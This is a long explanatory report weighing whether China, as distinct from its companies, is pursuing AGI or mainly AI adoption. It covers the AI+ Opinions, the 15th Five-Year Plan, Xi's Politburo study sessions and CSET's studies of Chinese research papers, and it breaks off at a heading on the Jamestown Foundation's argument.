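# Whether China is racing toward AGI, and how its AI goals differ from those of the United States

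## What AGI, diffusion and racing mean, and who sets AI goals in each country

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at essentially all mental work. Several American companies say they are building it, and American officials and executives often describe the work as a race with China. Doug Burgum, the US secretary of the interior, has warned of an "AI arms race", and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has said that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, pointed out in early 2025 that people who make such statements assume China is also moving quickly toward AGI. Chinese policy mostly concerns using AI across the economy and doing without foreign chips, although the founders of several Chinese AI companies name AGI as their goal. Whether China is racing therefore depends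 largely on how one defines AGI and racing, and on whether "China" means the government or its companies.

### AGI, superintelligence and the frontier

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival the human brain and could serve in essentially any operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the definitions in common use. Some require a system to do most economically valuable work at human level, while others require it to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Others are based on thinking skills or on the effect on the whole economy.

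*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and measures them with adapted psychological tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory the weakest domain. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, sets a lower bar, describing AGI as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities, so people who share the goal of AGI may want quite different systems.

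Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. On 29 September 2026, however, President Donald Trump issued an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in general, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. An American document that calls for leadership in "super intelligence" may therefore concern ordinary software. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) has been ambiguous for longer. It can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which handles many tasks without matching people at all of them.

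A frontier model is one at or near the best capability reached anywhere at the time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold of model size or training effort, so last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one today. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI, and the processing power they supply. Companies need a great deal of it both to train a frontier model and to serve a chatbot to millions of people, so a new data centre is ambiguous evidence about AI goals until one knows what runs in it.

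### Diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, services and government. A country can lead in diffusion without building the technology. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) measures diffusion as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. In the first quarter of 2026, the United Arab Emirates ranked first at 70.1%, while the United States, whose companies build the leading models, ranked 21st at 31.3%. The Emirates have no model in the world's top 200, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, which lists seven countries that do: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel.

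China is not among the top 25 economies in Microsoft's ranking of AI usage, but this is weak evidence about AI diffusion in China. Microsoft starts with usage data from its own products and adjusts for market share and internet access. It also counts individual users, so the ranking captures little of the use in factories and government offices that Chinese planners have in mind.

### Four questions in one claim

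The claim that China is racing toward AGI contains at least four questions:

1. Is AGI a goal?
2. Do the people in charge believe it is near?
3. Have they committed money and talent because they believe that?
4. Does fear of a rival set their pace?

ChinaTalk uses the slang term "AGI-pilled" for the belief that AI able to surpass people across essentially all relevant cognitive domains will probably arrive within years rather than decades. Someone who believes this has a reason to invest on a very large scale. But a government can also name AGI as a goal without setting a date or budgeting much for it, as governments do with fusion power. It can also spend heavily on AI hardware for other reasons. China's third state semiconductor fund is worth $47 billion, and ChinaTalk observes that narrower economic or military concerns could justify it just as well. Two countries can also compete hard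 over AI products or military uses of AI when neither expects AGI soon.

Two Chinese documents from March 2026 show how the answers can differ. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities to 2030, encourages the exploration of "development pathways" toward *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The government's annual work report, which covers a single year, leaves the term out. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, discusses the pair in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project. She concludes that Beijing regards the subject as worth several years of research and as insufficiently pressing for a one-year agenda. On her reading something like AGI is a goal, if a minor one, and officials are not acting as though it were near. (A work report is selective, so an omission from it is only a hint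 about what officials believe.)

The same plan leaves the question about money open, because it provides for exploring very large computing clusters that could serve AI of any kind. It is much more explicit about rivals. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another contributor to the forum, points to its phrases about winning "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". The plan therefore presents technology as a contest between countries but gives AGI only a small place in it.

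### Who can hold a goal in China

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian advises anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI to first specify what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. Her example is an online community called Way to AGI, whose wiki has drawn more than two million visitors. Among its hundreds of documents, she found two articles about AGI as a concept. Much of the rest taught people to build simple chatbots and make money from them, so the term's popularity in China is a poor guide to anyone's plans.

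The Communist Party directs the Chinese state. The Politburo leads the Party, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes its smaller Standing Committee as the country's top decision-making body. Xi Jinping is both head of the Party and president. The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, is the cabinet. CSIS notes that a 2018 restructuring moved a significant part of the council's authority to the Party. Ministries and regulators turn the leadership's priorities into rules and budgets, and some of them can hold a company back. Baidu, the search company, showed a first version of its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but had to wait months for the internet regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence.

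Cities and provinces have more freedom than this hierarchy suggests. *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2025) draws on the work of political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang, one of its co-authors, who describes a system in which the central government sets the direction and local governments improvise. They improvise partly for their own reasons. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often with little regard for demand, and that the new plan returns control over this construction to the central government.

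State institutes such as Pengcheng Laboratory and the Shanghai AI Laboratory do research, and their heads can have direct access to the leadership. Gao Wen, who heads Pengcheng, once briefed Xi on AI. Private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba choose their own models and products within the state's rules. According to Charles Sun of Yale, also in the forum, the state does not direct firms to build particular models or adopt particular chips. It uses financial incentives to encourage the choices it prefers, such as a proposed 20% advantage for domestic products when government buyers compare bids. Firms that respond to these incentives may share the state's aim or may only want the contract.

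### Who can hold a goal in the United States

The White House can declare a goal by executive order, and a later president can cancel the order. An order in the Federal Register (2025) made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed the president's advisers on science and technology, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to prepare an action plan with other officials within 180 days. The plan came out in July 2025 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Dominance in AI is a different goal from AGI, and a government could pursue dominance through chip sales or wide adoption.

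Congress passes laws and appropriates money, and even the order on dominance takes its definition of AI from a statute. Agencies carry out policy through purchases, research grants and export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and remote computing power to China. The companies decide for themselves what to build, and private money pays for most of it. Costigan argues that American discussion of AGI largely follows what the heads of these companies say, whereas in China officials signal to companies what to focus on. Chorzempa likewise finds that the two governments' AI plans differ most on the role of the state.

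When people call the United States AGI-focused and China application-focused, they usually have American companies and the Chinese government in mind. A fair comparison would match governments with governments and companies with companies.

### How to read Chinese policy documents

Sun and colleagues rank the central government's formal directives by legal force. National laws and decisions of the National People's Congress, the legislature, rank highest. Administrative regulations come next, typically from the State Council or the general office of the Party's Central Committee, followed by the rules of individual ministries. Ministries and provinces also take direction from Politburo readouts, the official summaries of leadership meetings, although these are not laws.

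The force of the wording also varies within a document. Sun and colleagues sorted paragraphs from central directives of 1949 to 2023 into five types: prohibitions, authorisations, mandates under pressure, calls for flexible action, and deliberately ambiguous passages that leave lower levels to decide. Three trained coders began with an agreement score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement, and reached 0.86 after three months of practice. The collection ends before the 15th Five-Year Plan, but an instruction to "explore" something is surely closer to encouragement than to a mandate. Since even trained coders initially disagreed about how to classify some passages, one translated phrase is not enough to establish China's intentions.

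Analysts therefore trace how lower levels of the system interpret a phrase used by the leadership. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, a Politburo readout stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. ChinaTalk recounts that a couple of months later, an article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, referred back to the meeting and explained the term by contrasting specialised AI with general-purpose AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then made it a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, when American companies were working with clusters of 100,000. This sequence is good evidence of how the bureaucracy understood the phrase in 2023, but it is weaker evidence of what Xi or the Politburo meant, and it is now three years old.

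| Signal | What it can show | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo readout or study session | The subject has the top leaders' attention, and they have approved this wording | What they mean by a contested term, or how soon they expect results |
| State Council opinions, such as those of August 2025 on the AI+ programme for putting AI into most sectors | Which tasks ministries and provinces should take up | That money will follow, or that leaders have ruled out other aims |
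| Five-year plan | How priorities rank, and how they have shifted since the last plan | What the country will actually achieve or attempt by the end date |
| Ministry call for projects | How one ministry turned a slogan into projects of a definite size | That other ministries or the leadership read the slogan the same way |
| City or provincial measures | Where local subsidies and compute are on offer | Central intent, since localities also compete for investment |
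| Explanatory article in Party media | An interpretation that the Party is willing to publish | That the leadership has settled on that interpretation |

Party media can carry conflicting views. In February 2025 Gao Wen wrote in *People's Daily* of a transition "from weak AI to strong AI", a much more ambitious account than the newspaper's 2023 explanation. Local measures are weak evidence of national goals for a different reason. Brookings' *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* explains that a central circular bars governments from using lower-level regulatory documents to create licences or penalties without legal authority. But a city can easily offer money and computing power, and it has good reason to label the offer with whatever term Beijing currently favours.

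Five-year plans need particular care because readers tend to mistake them for forecasts. By Chorzempa's count, the new plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, which shows that AI has become a higher priority but reveals little about AGI. Jeremy Wallace, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out in the DigiChina forum that China has tended to exceed its clean-energy plans, with annual additions of solar capacity rising from 55 gigawatts in 2021 to 315 in 2025, far more than the previous plan projected. A cautious line about *tongyong rengong zhineng* in a plan that runs to 2030 therefore does not rule out a much larger effort before then.

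## The view that China seeks adoption rather than AGI

Many analysts of Chinese policy think the government wants AI in use everywhere and gives AGI little weight. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute in May 2025, was an early statement of this view. It described China's race as one of "embedding AI throughout its economy as quickly as possible". Rinehart drew on ChinaTalk's observation that some delegates at the 2023 session of the national legislature had cheered for an AGI moonshot, but a year later most of them saw AGI as a distant goal, detached from China's economic reality.

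Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke went further that September, in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*. They argue that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as the justification. Most of China's influential policy advisers, they write, regard current AI methods as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They add that after Chinese companies matched Western models, with Zhipu's GLM-4 in early 2024 and DeepSeek's V3 at the end of that year, the government responded by promoting adoption harder. They report no sign of a Chinese equivalent to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

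ChinaTalk presented the dispute in early 2025 as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic's best anecdote is that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, met Premier Li Qiang, supposedly to discuss that year's government work report. The report then promised wide application of large models, along with AI phones and computers, under a programme that the Skeptic translates as "AI + literally anything but AGI". Nobody outside the meeting knows what Liang asked for, so the anecdote is suggestive at most. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government, but warned that the arguments could soon be out of date.

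The fullest version of this view comes from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan (2026) said that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". Two months earlier, in *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) had explained why they might think this way. People in China are less certain than American technologists that larger versions of today's models will lead to AGI, and they rarely predict it within a few years. They also see less danger in coming second. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, told a conference at Tsinghua University that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown that it works, as they did with electric vehicles. Finally, Beijing treats AI much as it treated the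 internet, which Chan notes nobody "won" and which Beijing promoted across the economy through a 2015 programme called Internet+.

Yao's argument gives more reason to doubt that China is racing toward AGI than to doubt that it wants AGI. A government that expects to catch up soon after the Americans reach AGI has little reason to hurry, but it may still want the technology.

AI is still "far and away" the technology Chinese leaders care about most, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who was interviewed for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026). He says Xi values AI because it enables a huge number of industries, whereas Americans judge each new result by how close it brings them to AGI.

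### The AI+ Opinions of August 2025

The main document behind this view is a set of Opinions on the AI+ initiative, which the State Council (2025) addressed to every province and ministry. It put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, in charge of coordination. The Opinions cover six fields:

- **Science and technology:** scientific models, shared datasets and faster discovery.
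- **Industry:** factories, farming and services, including companies that build their whole operation around AI.
- **Consumption:** new devices and services, from AI phones to companionship apps.
- **People's livelihoods:** work, education, health and care of the elderly.
- **Governance:** city management, public security, online control and environmental monitoring.
- **Global cooperation:** open-source AI, help for poorer countries and support for the United Nations as the main forum for AI rules.

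The targets run to 2035. The wording below is from the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Year | Numerical target | Other aims |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | "penetration rate of new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" above 70% | "broad and deep integration" of AI with the six fields |
| 2030 | "adoption rate" of the same devices and agents above 90% | the intelligent economy as "a major growth pole" |
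| 2035 | none | a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society", in support of socialist modernisation |

The percentages count devices and agents (software that carries out tasks for a user). The State Council's list of new-generation devices includes connected cars, AI-powered phones and computers, robots, smart home equipment and wearables. The figure could therefore rise a long way as people replace their old phones, even if no factory changes how it works. Commentators often describe the target as much broader. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, gives the goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, and American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026) applies both percentages to the six fields. But the Opinions set no number for integrating AI with the six fields, and the 70% that follows in the same sentence covers only devices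 and agents.

The Opinions also give no baseline or method of measurement, so it would be hard to show that China had missed the target. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, calls the numbers aspirational and notes that other observers read them as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts. More detailed plans follow for each sector and province. A January 2026 plan for manufacturing sets 2027 targets of three to five general-purpose industrial models in use, 1,000 industrial agents and 500 demonstration projects, according to American Affairs.

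The State Council covers model research after the six fields, in a section on "basic support capabilities". It asks for stronger basic theory, "multi-path technology exploration", new model architectures and more efficient training. It also asks for breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and for encouragement of researchers who explore AI's "uncharted territories". These are instructions to do frontier research, but they set no targets or dates.

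The Opinions contain neither *tongyong rengong zhineng* nor any term for superintelligence. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*, a commentary published the same month, calls this a "glaring omission" and concludes that China is really racing against its own demographic and economic clock. The omission is somewhat meaningful because the Politburo had used *tongyong rengong zhineng* in public two years earlier, which gave the drafters a precedent. Concealment is an unlikely explanation, as Chan points out, because local governments use the term openly and the state lets company founders talk about AGI as often as they like.

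### Adoption in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The March 2026 plan makes AI+ part of the national programme for the rest of the decade. It mentions exploring *tongyong rengong zhineng* briefly, but has a long list of measures to make AI cheaper and easier to use. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in the DigiChina forum, picks out government purchases of computing services, compute leasing, lower computing costs for small and medium-sized firms, and high-quality datasets for particular sectors. The planners also want national bases where companies can test applications, and want the state to share risk with investors in new industries.

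A firm that rents computing power from a large cloud provider can start using AI without buying scarce chips. Chinese organisations have been slow to do this. Kendra Schaefer cites a state think tank's estimate of about 28% for cloud utilisation in China, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. The plan therefore promotes public cloud services.

The obstacle for self-driving cars is legal, and the plan calls for legislation and "sandbox" regulation, which lets companies operate within limited zones while officials work out the rules. Angela Huyue Zhang of the University of Southern California reports in the same forum that robotaxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities by March 2026, while American authorities had permitted commercial service in only six. That is progress in one use of AI, but it is little evidence of progress toward the 70% target, which depends mostly on phones,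 computers and software.

### Why adoption appeals to Beijing

The economic case begins with a shrinking workforce. Trivium China puts the share of people over 60 at about 22% in 2025 and expects it to reach 32.5% by 2035. The fertility rate in 2024 was 1.0 children per woman, less than half the rate needed to keep the population stable. The leadership still wants average economic growth of at least 4.5% a year through 2035. With fewer workers and perhaps less capital, most of that growth has to come from total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The NDRC wrote in an explainer published with the Opinions that AI+ can "reshape the path to improving total factor productivity".

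Another motive for promoting AI adoption is weak domestic demand. Households spend less than planners would like, and a property slump has worsened the problem. This helps explain why a national AI strategy covers wearables and housekeeping services at such length. Trivium China suggests that officials hope for consumer spending soon and productivity gains later.

China also has many places to use AI. The State Council names abundant data, a complete industrial system and extensive application scenarios as the country's advantages, and VandeHei reports that more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China. But China has difficulty moving research from the laboratory to the factory. Ben Murphy of CSET explains in the DigiChina forum that a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States comes from state universities and institutes,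 which are far removed from the companies that could use them.

China's weakness in adopting new technology makes it harder to infer its AI goals from its policies. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University whom Trivium China quotes, argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at pioneering technologies than at spreading them through the economy. Beijing wants state-owned industrial companies to lead in using AI, but in a 2022 survey only 4.5% of their executives said that digital transformation was meeting expectations. If Ding is right, officials would write a great deal about adoption whatever they thought of AGI, because adoption is where companies most need a push, whereas DeepSeek needed no State Council directive to build a strong model.

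The motives can also conflict. Youth unemployment stood at 19% in September 2026, according to VandeHei, and rapid automation could raise it. The State Council's answer is to steer innovation toward areas that create jobs and to use AI in positions employers struggle to fill.

Most of these motives are also reasons to want AGI, if one expects it soon. A country running short of workers would benefit greatly from AI that could do any job. Chinese laboratories tend to define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Asia Society's account of China's main AI conference. Ageing and slow growth therefore favour adoption over AGI only if AGI is far away or current methods will not reach it. The adoption view depends heavily on what Chinese leaders expect, and the evidence about their expectations is mostly that they have not discussed them.

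### Efficiency, adoption and physical integration

Scarce compute is the only motive that clearly separates the pursuit of adoption from the pursuit of AGI. American export controls and smaller budgets leave Chinese companies with far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. In March 2026, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, also by Chan, argued that Chinese companies have turned to contests that depend less on computing power.

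One is efficiency. Chinese developers often use "mixture-of-experts" designs, in which only part of a model works on each piece of text, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. Chan says Alibaba's version of quantization halves the memory a model needs without reducing its performance, though he added in his testimony a month later that extreme quantization does make models worse. Some of the apparent efficiency may come from distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Several American laboratories have accused Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of the Chinese results, because the companies also publish innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine.

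Another contest is over whose models people use. Most leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and then sell services around them. VandeHei reports that by September 2026, five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to AI, came from Chinese firms. This adoption differs from the kind in the AI+ targets, because a programmer in California who picks a cheap Chinese model doesn't raise productivity in Chinese factories.

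The remaining contest Chan describes is physical integration, meaning AI in cars, phones, drones and robots. To show what China's supply chains can do, Chan cites an announcement by Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, that it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Many of those robots may be doing little useful work yet.

Chan acknowledges that necessity drives part of this approach, which makes it weaker evidence of what China wants. A company short of chips will work on efficiency whether it wants to build AGI or cheap chatbots, and each efficiency gain lets it train a more capable model on the same hardware. Government policy is somewhat better evidence of a real preference. When Washington relaxed its export controls on the H200, one of Nvidia's advanced chips, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry.

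### Whether adoption excludes AGI

The absence of AGI from an adoption plan is weak evidence that China is indifferent to it, because such a plan is meant to tell ministries and provinces how to use AI. Much of a similar American document would read the same way. Martin Chorzempa finds "striking similarities" between the Chinese five-year plan and the White House's AI Action Plan of 2025. Both aim to speed up development and diffusion, and both favour open-source models. Trivium China emphasises the omission of AGI but does not claim that the state refuses to support AGI research. It even thinks Beijing might issue an AGI policy if the rest of the world keeps talking about the subject, as Beijing did for the metaverse after Mark Zuckerberg made that fashionable.

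Adoption could also support frontier work. Customers bring in revenue, developers learn from their use where a product fails, and steady demand gives chipmakers a reason to expand. The State Council adds government procurement and "patient capital" from investors who can wait years for a return. Revenue is the weakest part of this argument so far, because open models bring in much less money than the subscriptions that American companies sell, and many Chinese AI companies are struggling to make a profit, as Arcesati notes. Heavy promotion of cheap applications could even draw engineers and chips away from frontier research.

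In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, published the opposite reading of AI+. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the Opinions "codified AGI-linked targets" and that the Party sees frontier breakthroughs and diffusion as reinforcing each other. The text of the Opinions does not support the claim about targets, because its only percentages concern devices and agents. The claim about reinforcement has more support. Someone who already believed that China was pursuing AGI could reasonably point to "multi-path technology exploration", the new architectures and the very large clusters, but a government that wanted only better industrial software and less dependence on Nvidia could have written the same phrases.

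An essay in American Affairs takes a position between the two. It treats the emphasis on diffusion as a sincere judgment about where the benefits of AI will appear, but says the central government has not settled on a single path and is supporting several. It also says there are new reasons to think Party officials take superintelligence seriously.

AI+ can most plausibly be read as a step toward AGI where it concerns robots. Many Chinese researchers doubt that language models alone will ever amount to AGI and expect it to require experience of the physical world. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian contrasts this view with the American picture of a sudden leap driven by software. CSET describes a local version of the Chinese view in Wuhan, where exposing AI to real-world problems is supposed to bring general AI closer. On this theory, a robot on a car assembly line is both a case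 of adoption and an experiment on the way to AGI, so a policy document promoting such robots would look the same whether the aim was adoption or AGI. The State Council does ask for intelligent robots and for "AI social experiments", but it justifies them by better products and public services. According to Chan, local governments have also helped set up laboratories where human operators generate training data for robots, but a company that wants to sell warehouse robots needs such data as much as a researcher who hopes to reach AGI.

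## The view that China is pursuing AGI through state planning

Some analysts think that, beyond its adoption targets, the Chinese state also wants AGI and is working toward it through national plans, leadership instructions and public research institutes. Matthew Johnson made the boldest case for this view in an October 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation. William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert for open-source analysis of China, and Huey-Meei Chang have made a similar argument for longer at CSET. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) described a state-backed plan to gain a "first-mover advantage" by modelling human cognition.

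The view is plausible on its face, because a government can promote warehouse robots this year and also fund a laboratory that hopes to build AGI much later. It is harder to show that the Chinese leadership treats AGI as a priority.

### Jamestown's argument, step by step

Johnson calls AGI a "top-priority project" of the Party's technology planning. In the Jamestown Foundation article he builds the case in five steps:

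1. In 2017 the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan made general and generalisable AI a research target, so official talk of the "frontier" has included AGI from the start.
2. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a lever of national power and called for disruptive breakthroughs. Johnson thinks the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions", although Xi did not use the term.
3. From 2020 Beijing and then other places set up institutes, subsidies and competitions for AGI by name. In 2024 the software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, added a centre for AGI software.
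4. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi urged the Politburo to take the lead in AI. Johnson reads this as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI as something within reach.
5. In June 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology planned the use of large models in manufacturing, and in August the State Council issued the AI+ Opinions. By then, Johnson concludes, AGI was part of national industrial strategy.

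These steps depend on the idea that frontier research and diffusion are "inseparable pillars" of one programme. Widespread use of AI brings growth, commercial returns and public acceptance of Party rule, while breakthroughs give China technology that no foreign government can withhold. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products. If this is right, a target for AI agents does not suggest that China is indifferent to AGI, because the spread of agents helps to sustain the research.

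### What Xi told the Politburo in 2018 and 2025

The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks. An outside expert lectures on one subject, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech, which the state news agency Xinhua summarises. By April 2025 only two sessions had dealt with AI, according to a translator's note in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

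In October 2018, after a lecture by Gao Wen, Xi told Politburo members to support scientists in charging into the "no man's land" beyond the technological frontier, according to the translation in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). He wanted "transformative and disruptive breakthroughs" in theories, methods, tools and systems, and a place for China in the front ranks of theoretical research. He also described AI as a way to gain the initiative in global technological competition.

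Much of the same speech, however, was about applications in industrial upgrading, education, medicine, elderly care, domestic service, smart cities and public security. Xi wanted demand to guide the technology's development, and he asked for a structure in which innovation and industrial application "mutually support each other". Johnson does not quote that phrase, although it supports his two pillars better than most of the phrases he does quote.

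Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at the April 2025 session. Johnson quotes one phrase from the session four times, "seize this critical moment and win superiority" in CSET's translation. According to Xinhua's summary, Xi used the phrase when he said that to win superiority in AI, China has to achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He went straight on to advanced chips, basic software, and a system of hardware and software under China's own control. Xinhua's headline listed his instructions as to be self-reliant, be "strongly oriented toward applications" and develop AI in an orderly way. Johnson leaves out the phrase about applications.

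Each speech therefore supports two readings. Xi's calls for breakthroughs in basic theory, and especially for superiority, would be hard to explain if he wanted only better factory software. But worry about American chip controls could also explain almost everything he said in 2025. He did not mention AGI in either session, and the omission in 2025 is more significant because the Politburo had already used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* in 2023.

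The 2025 text better fits the reading that China is focused on applying AI. Johnson presents that year's session as the "culmination of a seven-year evolution" toward AGI, but the bolder language about the frontier comes from 2018. The 2025 summary no longer mentioned the "no man's land" or the front ranks of theory, and chips had become central. Four months later, however, the State Council brought back the image of uncharted territory in the AI+ Opinions.

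### CSET's study of Chinese papers

Hannas and Chang rely more on scientists' work than on leaders' statements. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) described the work of about 30 Chinese organisations. A year later, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* checked scientists' public claims to be working toward general AI against papers from 2018 to 2022.

The team first listed a dozen areas in which progress might lead to AGI, such as memory, reasoning, robotics, reinforcement learning and brain-like chips. It searched journal databases in Chinese and English and retrieved about 500 documents. It then scored the relevant papers, giving two points if its expert thought a paper significant and one point each for the standing of the journal, national funding, citations and downloads. For papers with at least three points, the team looked up the authors' other work,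 which added about 130 papers. It then searched by leading scientist, funding code, institute and conference, and several rounds of pruning left 850 papers.

Only 61 of these papers discussed AGI in general without tackling a particular problem. The rest qualified because their subjects, such as teaching a system to recognise patterns from a few examples, looked like steps toward AGI, whether or not the researchers had AGI in mind.

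CSET concluded that Chinese research on general AI was real, involved a broad pool of talent and was concentrated in Beijing, where five institutions accounted for about 70% of the 850 papers. Foreign partners contributed to the research but did not drive it. The papers had more than 2,000 authors, and one of the ten most prolific was Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018.

CSET's study *China's Cognitive AI Research* says that China's claims to be working toward AGI are genuine. Its one-page summary goes further and says that China is moving toward broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy", but the papers do not establish that.

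### From research activity to national priority

One reason is that the team looked for work that resembled steps toward AGI and set aside thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, surveillance and other applications. As CSET acknowledges, the collection does not represent Chinese AI research as a whole, and outsiders cannot reproduce the selection because it depended on expert opinion. The 850 papers prove that such research exists, but not how large a share of Chinese effort it takes.

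The share was probably small. In an endnote, CSET cites a Stanford count of 9,660 AI papers written jointly by Chinese and American researchers in 2021 alone. For a research system of that size, 850 papers over five years is a modest number, though the comparison is rough because CSET never tried to find every relevant paper.

Scientists also choose their subjects for reasons that have little to do with the leadership, including curiosity, career prospects and research trends abroad. A state grant shows that officials were willing to fund a project, but to tell whether they ranked it above others, one would need to know how much money went to AGI and what received less as a result. American universities also publish plenty of work on machine memory and reasoning, and this doesn't prove that the White House has a plan for AGI.

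Publications can also understate a national effort. CSET points out that countries do not share their strategic research, so a secret programme could be much larger than the public literature suggests. This is a fair warning about relying on papers, but it is not evidence that such a programme exists.

The study is also dated. Almost all its papers predate the boom that followed ChatGPT, and it did not focus specifically on large language models. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) followed up with a smaller search for papers from 2021 onward, reported in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*. They found 78 papers, rejected 15 as off topic, reviewed the other 63 and listed 24 that dealt with weaknesses of language models, such as poor reasoning and invented facts.

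Hannas and colleagues also collected statements by senior scientists. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compared China's work on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, expected larger models to keep improving but thought human-level AI would need experience of the world. Hannas and colleagues conclude that China is backing several routes to general AI at once, including robots and models of the brain, and could end up ahead if language models stop improving.

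Many of these statements date from 2023 and 2024, before language models became much better at reasoning, and opinion in China has since changed. Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

The 2025 report calls general AI China's "state-sponsored goal" and defines it as AI that matches or exceeds most human cognitive skills. It cites the team's own 2022 report for this goal, but in 2022 Hannas and colleagues rejected the term AGI as ambiguous and found that the Chinese term could cover AI less capable than people. A state can sponsor "more broadly capable" AI without aiming for human-level AI. Hannas and Chang have since been more definite about the language, telling Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that Chinese documents use the two terms interchangeably and that both countries mean the same "endgame".

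The Washington Times (2025) reported that experts from the Georgetown team had briefed top American officials on how China is using brain-computer interfaces to augment human thinking. CSET had earlier identified 4,078 papers on such interfaces by Chinese authors, but only a few focused specifically on AGI.

### Problems in the Jamestown argument

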